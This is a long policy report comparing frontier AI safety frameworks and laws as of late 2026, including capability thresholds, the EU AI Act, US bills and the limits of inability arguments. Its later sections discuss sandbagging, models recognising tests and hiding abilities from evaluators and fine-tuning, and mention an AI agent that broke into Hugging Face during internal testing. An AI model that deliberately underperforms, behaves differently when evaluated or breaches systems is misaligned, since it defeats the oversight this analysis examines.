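*Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (Techkoll, 2026), an AI-written summary published on a Swedish news site on 19 November, relayed a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic had activated part of its policy just before its stock market listing. Anthropic's prospectus shows which part, and *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article co-written with a bot, compares successive versions of it. In an early November version, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress. On 10 November, it wrote that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", and that it was not relying on what it had observed from current models.

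One day earlier, Anthropic had said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the wording lets Anthropic count an expected acceleration. This makes the trigger fire earlier, which is useful when most of the evidence arrives late, but it also makes the determination depend on forecasts that outsiders can't check.

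METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research and estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed most of the increase to AI. Because the interval extends well above and below the threshold of two, this estimate alone could not show whether Anthropic had crossed it.

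Earlier models raised the same difficulty. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that the figures in the private version of the report implied an acceleration of 1.97, but most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold. Readers cannot settle the question themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster.

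Under Version 3.4, Anthropic plans to respond to this threshold by running ambitious research projects on security, logging all critical AI development work and having AI search the logs for threats, assessing its models' alignment systematically, and building an internal team that finds more jailbreaks than its public bug bounty does. It will then report on this work in Risk Reports that at least one outside expert reviews. Anthropic had already announced in April that the security projects had begun, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it met the jailbreak goal on 6 October, a month before it declared that the threshold had been reached.

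The determination did not oblige Anthropic to make a strong argument before training or releasing anything. That obligation depends on the competitive conditions described above, and in its filing Anthropic says only that it is still "evaluating the implications". The rules also apply awkwardly to a threshold that a company meets on the basis of what it expects, because the determination concerns the company's rate of progress while some of the consequences apply to individual models. For example, a Risk Report must have an outside review if it is heavily redacted and covers a highly capable model, but Anthropic has not said that any particular model qualifies.

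On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve future ones. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, adds that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and had recently paused general releases of new frontier models. Amodei called the training delay proactive. The report does not link these steps to the threshold, and under version 3.4 Anthropic could have taken them without crossing one.

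More changes to the policy are likely. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, citing TechCrunch, reports that the company was considering an update to keep humans in control of frontier development. On 5 November, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised a report on how the company measures up to the policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

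### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement capabilities, with a High and a Critical level for each. A model is High in biology if it gives people with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. It is Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. Critical self-improvement means fully automated AI research. One sign would be producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's threshold requires only a doubling of the pace, so the pace METR measured at Anthropic would probably fall well short of OpenAI's threshold.

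OpenAI staff write a Capabilities Report on whether a model has reached a capability threshold and a Safeguards Report on whether the protections are sufficient. The Safeguards Report must identify the safeguards against each route to severe harm, present evidence that they work, and assess the remaining risk. OpenAI doesn't call this report a safety case, but it has most of the parts of one. The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but the policy sets no numerical limit. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews both reports and makes a recommendation, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can reverse the decision.

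OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it releases a model that is High in biology or cybersecurity, whereas High self-improvement calls only for stronger security. At Critical, the safeguards must also be in place during development, and OpenAI promised to halt further development until it had worked out what those safeguards should be. Like Anthropic, it left itself room to respond to competitors. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements, provided that it says so publicly and judges that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

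In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would rewrite the framework. Its September guidelines on training runs and its November document *Managing frontier AI risk* both go further than the 2025 text in setting conditions on training and internal use. Neither is called a third version of the framework, so anyone who needs the current rules should check whether one has been published.

### Google DeepMind's safety case reviews

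Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The third version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, sets them for weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and machine learning research, and takes a more exploratory approach to models that might undermine human control. One of the machine learning research levels describes a model that can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. Another describes a model whose use has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate. This second level can be met only after the acceleration has happened, a delay that Anthropic's "observe or expect" wording avoids.

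Google DeepMind tests its models for early warning signs so it can prepare a response before a model reaches a capability threshold. Once a model reaches a threshold that matters for its release, staff write a safety case showing how they have reduced the risk to a manageable level, and a corporate governance body inside Google must find it adequate before general release. The 2025 version of the policy extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that reach the advanced research thresholds, since such models could do harm without being released to customers.

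Of the three companies' written policies, Google DeepMind's is the clearest example of a threshold that triggers a safety case before a gate. However, its gate is narrower than the one Anthropic had in 2025 because it does not cover training. Google DeepMind also notes that some protections lose much of their value unless other developers adopt them, so it too has left room to consider what its competitors do. It published earlier versions in May 2024 and February 2025, and at that rate a successor to the third would be due by the second half of 2026.

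| Policy | Example of a threshold | Document | Who approves it | What it can hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (May 2025 to February 2026) | Automating the work of an entry-level researcher | Affirmative case on misalignment, alongside Capability and Safeguards Reports | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Release and further training |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (from July 2026) | Doubling the pace of AI progress, observed or expected | Risk Report; a strong argument only in certain competitive situations | The same two, plus the board and the trust if the case relies on comparison with other developers | Development and deployment, only in those situations |
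| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Meaningful help for novices in creating known biological threats (High) | Capabilities Report and Safeguards Report | Chief executive or delegate, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Release at High; development too at Critical |
| Google DeepMind, version 3 (September 2025) | Automating the work of any Google team that improves AI | Safety case | A corporate governance body | General release; large-scale internal use at advanced research levels |

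## Laws and bills that tie written safety justifications to compute, revenue or capability

Only a legislature can change a statute, whereas a company can rewrite its own safety policy, as Anthropic did in February 2026. Legislators have mostly not used the companies' capability thresholds as triggers. The EU and several US states have passed laws that apply above a set number of training operations, often combined with a revenue threshold, and that leave each company to define its own capability thresholds. In early December 2026, the clearest requirement in force for developers to argue in writing that a model's risks were acceptable came from a European code of practice that companies sign voluntarily. The American state laws require disclosure and, in Illinois, audits.

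### The EU's presumption of systemic risk

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model belongs to this class if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This capability test is hard to apply because the most advanced models change every few months, so the Act also presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission can change this number as the technology develops.

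A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing this threshold or learning that it will, which can happen before training ends. Article 52 lets the developer include arguments that its model, because of its particular characteristics, exceptionally does not present systemic risk. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, it rejects them and the model is still classified as presenting systemic risk.

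This is called a rebuttable presumption. Suppose a company trains a general-purpose model with 2 × 10^25 operations and it turns out to be mediocre. Without the presumption, the Commission would have to gather evidence of the model's abilities before any extra duty began, and the company would hold nearly all of that evidence. The presumption requires the company to produce it, and the extra duties apply if the evidence is inconclusive.

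The Commission can also place a model below 10^25 operations in the class, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The criteria include the model's size, its benchmark results and how many businesses use it. In that case the Commission has to justify including the model. The number of operations therefore determines who has the burden of proof, but it doesn't settle the classification. In California's law, by contrast, 10^26 operations is part of the definition of a frontier model, so developers above that line can't argue for an exemption and officials can't add a dangerous model that falls below it.

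A developer's argument for leaving the class resembles a small safety case because it supports a claim about the model with evidence. But it is optional, and it concerns which rules apply, not whether the company may release the model. Developers who stay in the class must evaluate the model, including by attacking it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties do not include arguing that the remaining risk is acceptable, and developers do not need the Commission's approval to release. The Commission can later require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

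### The Code of Practice's Model Report

The argument that the Act leaves out appears in the Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote for the Commission and published in July 2025. Companies can follow the Code to show that they comply with the Act, and those that don't sign it have to show this by other adequate means. Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

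A signatory must first set out in a written framework how much risk it will accept from at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each danger, the company normally defines risk tiers based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be beyond any the model has reached. The company must also explain how it will judge whether a model at a given tier is acceptable, with a safety margin for flawed tests and safeguards that may fail.

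It then applies those criteria to the model. If it finds the risks acceptable, it may go ahead with development, release or use. Otherwise, it must add safeguards and reassess the risks, or restrict, withhold or recall the model.

The company records the outcome in a Model Report, which it normally has to send to the EU's AI Office by the time it releases the model. The report must contain most of what makes up a safety case. It must give a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins, and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It must also explain how the company reached its decision, including any part that outside evaluators played.

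Unlike in nuclear power, the company chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk, and the AI Office does not have to approve the report before the release. A weak argument can therefore satisfy the filing requirement, at least until the Commission investigates.

The EU's arrangement improves on most company policies in one respect, because the number of training operations triggers the duty to justify safety in writing, whatever the developer's own tests show. The developer uses capability tiers later, as part of that justification. So a developer that tests carelessly still has to write the report and explain to a regulator why its tests were good enough.

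### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. It covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Heavier duties apply to "large" frontier developers, those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

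A large developer must write, publish and follow a framework that describes the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it reviews its safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. When the developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally.

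These are all disclosure requirements. A company that finds a serious risk has to summarise what it found, but the law doesn't require it to argue that the risk is acceptable or to hold the model back.

SB 53 can still make a safety case compulsory indirectly, because a large developer must comply with the framework it has published. If Google DeepMind promises in its framework to make a safety case before general release, skipping one could expose the company to a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. But a company may drop such a promise if it publishes the revised framework and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic could therefore have dropped its affirmative case without breaking the law. A company that expects enforcement also has a reason to promise less in the first place.

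New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, now follows California's approach closely. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have gone further by forbidding large developers to release a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers would not have had to file a safety argument, but they would have needed one ready in case the state sued. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that replaced the ban with rules on published frameworks and incident reports.

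Annual independent compliance audits will begin in Illinois in 2028 under SB 315, according to *United States*, a survey of the new requirements by the lawyer Jonathan Tam. These audits check whether a company followed its own framework, so a company with a weak framework can pass every year.

California may soon go beyond requiring disclosure. Rob Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* describes recommendations from outgoing governor Gavin Newsom that would put every major developer under continuous outside evaluation. They would also let the state order an emergency shutdown of a model and cap the computing power that a company devotes to having AI systems do AI research. None of this was law when the legislature prepared to return on 7 December 2026, though the incoming governor had pledged to pursue it.

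### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal bill is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a much broader draft that they had published in June and that Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered at the time. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, writes that the FRONTIER Act would set obligations according to what a system can do. The text works differently. In the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the duties depend on training compute and on the developer's finances, in three tiers:

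| Tier | Trigger | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new release; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over 36 months | Publish and follow a framework; commission an annual compliance audit; register; summarise the risks of internal use every three months |
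| Very large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over 36 months | Hire a licensed outside organisation to assess whether its safeguards are adequate |

The highest tier would require much more than the state laws. An independent verification organisation, licensed by the Department of Commerce, would judge the framework itself and the safeguards behind it, not just whether the company had followed its own rules. It would have access to unredacted records and staff, and would have to report to the government and the company at least every six months. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, considers this the bill's main strength, because Congress would not have to write technical standards that soon went out of date.

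The company still wouldn't have to write a safety case, so the verifier would have to work out for itself why the company's safeguards might be enough. The bill directs Commerce to set minimum requirements for frameworks, and Commerce could use that regulation to require a structured argument in each one.

The verifier would also apply an unusual standard, under which safeguards are adequate if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and probability of both. If this means comparing expected values, a model with expected benefits of $50 billion would pass even with a 1% chance of a trillion-dollar catastrophe, because the expected loss would be only $10 billion. Under the British nuclear limits described earlier, a 1% chance of a catastrophe that caused deaths would be unacceptable, whatever the benefits.

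According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), which covers the July text, the Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order suspending the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A verifier that found such a risk would have 72 hours to refer it. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing, the reverse of the burden of proof in nuclear power. An unfavorable assessment that found no imminent danger would lead to recommended corrections, and the summary describes no power to hold back a release on that ground alone.

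The bill has made little progress. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records its referral to two House committees on 23 July, and Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a hearing in November. As introduced, the bill would have stopped states from imposing new duties of the same kind on developers. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would leave stronger state laws in force, but she had not released the full text by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that Obernolte was not formally a sponsor of the revision.

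### Licences, standards and shutdown powers in Congress

Two newer proposals would give the government a say before release. One is the MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, according to his press release on Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing regime, in which a developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model and independent organisations carry out the evaluations. Because a licence applicant bears the burden of proof, this bill comes closest of the federal bills to the nuclear model. How close depends on whether applicants must argue that their model is safe or only submit passing test scores.

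The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from two Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. They first outlined it on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). According to Hashim and colleagues, government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal or external use. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, could also make companies set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. These limits would regulate capability directly, which none of the compute-based laws do. Most of the provisions would take effect only after 18 months.

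The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, shows how much the choice of trigger can matter. It would require companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it covers systems that cost more than $100 million to train and, if an operator offers them to others, earned at least $500 million the year before. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. The bill might not have applied to that breach, which began during an internal test of an unreleased model, because it covers systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents inside structured testing.

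Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act, a framework that she has not yet introduced as a bill, starts with a threshold based on company value. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that a company worth $1 billion or more would need Congress to approve its right to operate. As with a safety case, developers of high-risk systems would have to demonstrate safety before release, but through tests in isolated government facilities.

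### What Anthropic and OpenAI have asked for

Anthropic gave competition as its reason for turning its safety argument into a recommendation for all developers. A law could address this by binding every developer. Anthropic showed members of Congress a draft bill, which Politico obtained in October 2026, but the bill did not make the recommendation a duty, at least as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises it. Independent evaluators would examine each company and its models periodically. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control. The government would therefore have had to show that a model was dangerous, without any developer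 having to show that its model was safe.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that Anthropic's draft bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it already was. Some of the draft's terms are less unusual than the criticism suggests, since the FRONTIER Act also reserves emergency orders for imminent danger and lets companies pay their compliance auditors as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. A larger difference is that the FRONTIER Act provides for a standing judgement on whether a company's safeguards are adequate. Within days, Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

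Amodei's outline of 30 November comes closer to requiring a safety argument when a model reaches a threshold. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, it includes mandatory risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, government authority to block models that outside testers find unsafe, and safety thresholds that a company must meet before advancing further. The bill text did not yet exist, so it was unclear whether the assessments would have to argue that the risk is acceptable.

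The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a June blueprint, apparently OpenAI's, that would have written the California, New York and Illinois rules into federal law and overridden the states. It would have kept compute and revenue as the triggers, and disclosure and audit as the duties. OpenAI's November proposal would instead make capability the trigger and require developers to show that their safeguards are adequate. Of the companies' legislative ideas, this proposal is the closest to the design in their own policies.

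The table shows where the main instruments stood in early December 2026.

| Instrument | Trigger | Kind of duty | Does the developer have to argue that risk is acceptable? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations, or designation | Notification, testing and risk reduction | No, but it may argue that the model is outside the class | In force |
| EU Code of Practice | Same as the Act | Model Report | Yes | In force for signatories |
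| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; $500 million revenue for most duties | Disclosure | No, unless its own framework promises it | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Similar to California's | Disclosure | No | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | Disclosure and compliance audit | No | Audits begin in 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | More than 10^26 operations; revenue and spending tiers | Disclosure, compliance audit and outside assessment | No; an outside body judges adequacy | In committee; under revision |
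| SAFE AI Act | Frontier models | Government testing against federal standards | Not as a separate written duty | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | Advanced models | Licence before release | Depends on what a licence application must contain | Introduced 3 December |
| Anthropic's October draft | Frontier developers | Outside evaluation | No | Leaked; Anthropic promised to revise it |

Bills that don't pass before the 119th Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won both chambers in November. President Trump could still veto the bills they pass, so Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) calls the scope and timing of any new law uncertain.

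### Why laws count operations and revenue

Companies can use phrases such as "significantly help" to trigger their own duties, because their own staff decide what the phrases mean. A legal trigger has to be clear enough that a judge and a company that would prefer a different answer both reach the same one. Experts could disagree about whether a chatbot significantly helped a novice, but checking whether a training run used more than 10^26 operations is mostly a matter of arithmetic on the company's computing records.

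Another advantage of compute is that the number of operations used in training stays the same even if elicitation is careless or the model recognises a test. Developers can also estimate this number in advance, so a legislature can make a duty apply from the start of a training run.

Revenue thresholds, by contrast, exempt universities and small companies from rules they could not afford to follow. They also let legislators regulate a handful of firms by choosing a figure that only those firms exceed.

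The most common objection to compute thresholds is that training a model of a given capability takes less compute over time. Anthropic's policy illustrates a normal year as one in which algorithmic efficiency triples. If that continued, a model as capable as one that needs 10^26 operations to train today would need about 3.3 × 10^25 next year, 1.1 × 10^25 the year after, and 3.7 × 10^24 in the third year, which is below even the EU's threshold. A fixed threshold therefore misses models as capable as those it once covered. As the largest training runs grow, it also covers more and more models that lag far behind the frontier but still exceed 10^26.

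Thresholds set in dollars become outdated faster than those set in compute. The Kill Switch Act's $100 million threshold is based on the cost of computing power, so cheaper hardware can bring a model below it, as can better algorithms. If cloud prices halved and a model needed a third as many operations, a $100 million training run would cost about $17 million.

Legislators can deal with drift by letting an official update the threshold, but the official must be able to move it in the right direction. The FRONTIER Act tells a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, to review its thresholds at least once every two years, taking advances in algorithms and hardware into account. Yet the official may only increase them. Better algorithms are a reason to lower a compute threshold, because they let smaller training runs produce dangerous models, but lowering it would take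 another act of Congress. The increase-only rule makes sense as protection for small developers, but it fails to protect against catastrophe when smaller runs become dangerous, which the review is supposed to catch.

Compute thresholds are worse at capturing abilities that a model gains after its main training run. California and the FRONTIER Act count the operations a developer uses for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a company can't avoid the threshold just by splitting the work into stages. (The EU has its own rule for companies that modify someone else's model.) But a small amount of computing can add a lot of ability. If a developer trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and adds 5 × 10^24 of reinforcement learning that makes it good at finding security holes, the total is 8.5 × 10^25 and the developer isn't covered. Giving a model a web browser or better tools adds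 no operations to the total.

The count also excludes computing power used to run a model, though a company with a large data centre can let a model work longer on each problem and run thousands of copies at once. Two companies with the same model therefore have the same duties even if one runs it on a hundred times as much hardware. The quarterly summaries in California and in the FRONTIER Act partly address this by covering risks from models used inside the company, but they apply only to developers that have already crossed the training-compute threshold.

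Revenue tests have a different weakness because they can miss even the most capable models if those models earn little. A laboratory that raises billions from investors and sells nothing would escape California's main duties. The FRONTIER Act adds a spending test, but a developer has to meet both tests. One that spent $20 billion over three years and earned $40 million would remain in the lowest tier, and if it kept its model in-house it would not even owe the report required with a release. Covering developers that meet either test would close that gap. The Kill Switch Act's revenue test depends on what the system itself earned in the previous year, so a newly released model may escape it while it is most likely to surprise people.

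How much these errors matter depends on what developers must do once a model crosses the threshold. If they only have to publish a document, covering too many harmless models is a small burden, and a legislature can reasonably set the compute threshold low. If they have to obtain a licence or write a full safety case, every unnecessary case takes up reviewers' time, so there will be pressure to raise the threshold, and a higher threshold will miss more of the dangerous models. The EU's presumption eases this problem because harmless models above the threshold can be exempted and dangerous ones below it can be added. American bills could copy this approach once the government has testers able to judge the exceptions, which the SAFE AI Act would provide.

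## Deciding that a model is below the threshold

When a developer decides that a model is below a capability threshold, it claims that the model is too weak to cause the harm the threshold covers, and it proceeds with its ordinary safeguards. That claim is a safety argument, and for most models it is the only one anybody makes. In the illustrative calculation above, 14.6 of the 20 models a year went ahead on the developer's own below-threshold determination, including every dangerous model the trigger missed.

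Company policies rarely require outsiders to check a decision that a model is below the threshold. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) let the company choose whether to consult outside experts before its final decision on a model. A yearly outside review checked whether staff had followed the procedure, not whether they had reached the right answer. Other companies promised less. Stelling and colleagues assessed twelve frameworks and gave seven of them a score of zero for the involvement of internal auditors. Only Anthropic's described in detail an executive responsible for managing risk.

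### The inability argument

Clymer and colleagues call this kind of reasoning an inability argument. They compare an AI system to a robber who might steal a diamond. One way to be sure the diamond is safe is to show that the robber is an infant who can't walk yet. Applied to a model, the argument has three premises:

1. Anyone who wants to cause the harm with this model needs it to have some ability X.
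2. If the model had X, the developer's tests would have revealed it.
3. The tests did not reveal X.

If all three are true, the model can't be used to cause the harm. The third is documented, so most of the uncertainty is about the other two.

In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) work through the argument for cyberattacks. They start with a risk model that specifies an attacker, a method and a target, such as a technical non-expert who uses the AI to find and exploit security holes in critical national infrastructure. Nobody can safely test that directly, so they substitute capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver must find a string of characters hidden in a computer system. They would set the passing score by measuring how well people at different skill levels do. The developer then has to show that a non-expert using the model does not reach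 the level of a cybersecurity apprentice.

To keep the work manageable, Goemans and colleagues require tests of at least the easiest routes to harm. They reason that a model that can't help with the least sophisticated attacks probably can't help with harder ones. This assumes that tasks that are hard for people are also hard for models, which may not be true of a model that fails beginners' exercises but is very good at one narrow expert task.

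Tests also can't cover attacks that nobody has thought of. For those, Goemans and colleagues rely on monitoring after release, a procedure for revising the safety case, and a plan for taking the model offline quickly. They acknowledge that harm could occur before monitoring detects it, that nobody can watch every use of a downloaded model, and that a company has strong commercial reasons not to withdraw a product. A determination that consists only of test results omits this part of the argument.

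The value of a clean result depends on the second premise. Suppose a developer thinks, before testing, that there is a 20% chance the model has X. If the tests would catch X 90% of the time, a clean result lowers that chance to about 2%. If they would catch it only half the time, a clean result lowers it only to about 11%. The system card could contain the same table of results in both cases.

Clymer and colleagues rate inability arguments as practical and potentially strong, but only for systems of limited usefulness. A system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably also have some dangerous abilities.

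### How tests can miss an ability

Weak elicitation is the most common reason for wrongly judging a model to be below a threshold. Goemans and colleagues describe a demanding standard, in which testers keep improving the prompts, tools and fine-tuning until further effort yields little. Developers have sometimes fallen well short of this. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons step by step before it answers, and best-of-N, in which testers keep the best of several attempts. In one domain, it also had not designed its tests to establish the safety margin it had promised.

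Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, which is plausible for the models of that time. But the public learned of them only because the company chose to disclose them. Anthropic also decided that its original schedule of testing every three months had led teams to prioritize frequent testing over better methods, so a policy that requires more determinations can make them worse. It moved to testing every six months.

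Even careful elicitation can miss a capability. Fine-tuning a model on worked solutions is the best available check for a hidden ability, but Clymer and colleagues point out that the examples may be too few, or may show one method when the model would succeed with another. Goemans and colleagues add that a government may have data the testers lack, such as a private collection of security flaws.

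The tests may also not resemble the harm. Goemans and colleagues warn that commercial pressure could lead evaluators to choose tasks the model does badly on. Scores on separate tasks may understate what a model can do when it combines those skills. Baselines are also unreliable because volunteers in a study don't have the motives or constraints of real attackers.

Proxy tasks can usually show that a model is below a threshold, but not that it has crossed one. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing whether a system can set up an account on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, as a proxy for whether it could support itself on the internet. A system that can't open the account almost certainly can't support itself online, but one that can might still fail at everything afterwards. Once a model passes such a test, the developer can no longer use it to show that the model is below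 the threshold. Developers can write harder tests, but these take longer to build and mark, and the next model may pass them too.

Models may also recognise that someone is testing them. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues thought current models very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, but later evidence is less reassuring. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed Claude Opus 4.6's internal representations of being under evaluation, some kinds of misbehaviour increased modestly, including cooperation with harmful instructions, according to a system card passage quoted in the second part of thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. This isn't evidence of sandbagging, because it concerns what the model was willing to do rather than what it could do, but it does suggest that results from a test the model has recognised may not carry over to real use.

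Running more tests does little to expose a model that is hiding an ability. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that if a model adopts a single strategy once it infers that it is under test, every trial reflects that one choice. A thousand trials may therefore give hardly more information than a few. Fine-tuning is a better check, because a model that was hiding an ability would also have to resist the training. Clymer and colleagues think sufficiently advanced systems might be able to do this.

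Finally, a model can gain abilities after the tests, especially from its scaffold, the software that gives it tools and organises its work. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, cites the Opus 4.6 system card, in which the model achieved a 427-fold speed-up with one experimental scaffold on a task where the threshold was 100-fold. Anthropic associated a 300-fold speed-up with about 40 hours of expert work. A determination made with a weaker scaffold covers only that combination of model and software, and someone else may build a better scaffold the following month.

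The usual protection is a safety margin. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing easier versions of each task. If a model manages only the easiest version, the margin is the gap between that version and a real attack. Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances" in widely accessible enhancements. Anthropic conceded that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to say exactly how large the margin should be. A wide margin is also easiest to demonstrate for weak models, which are the least worrying.

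### What a run of failures can prove

Even if the tests are realistic, the elicitation is thorough and the model isn't hiding any abilities, the number of trials limits what a result with no successes can show. If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%. For large n it is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

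Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended this rule to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995). A surgeon who has performed 300 operations without a particular complication can rule out, at that level of confidence, only complication rates above about 1%. Likewise, 300 failed attempts by a model rule out only success rates above about 1%. The last column of the table shows what the upper bound would mean for an attacker who can try 100 times.

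| Failures in a row | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Almost certain |
| 30 | 9.5% | Above 99.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |

The bound is the highest success rate reasonably compatible with the results, and the true rate may well be zero. But a developer that claims a model lacks a capability has to rule out dangerous success rates. Thirty failed attempts are still compatible with a model that succeeds one time in eleven. That is a serious ability if a user can easily retry, but it matters less if each attempt takes an attacker months of laboratory work.

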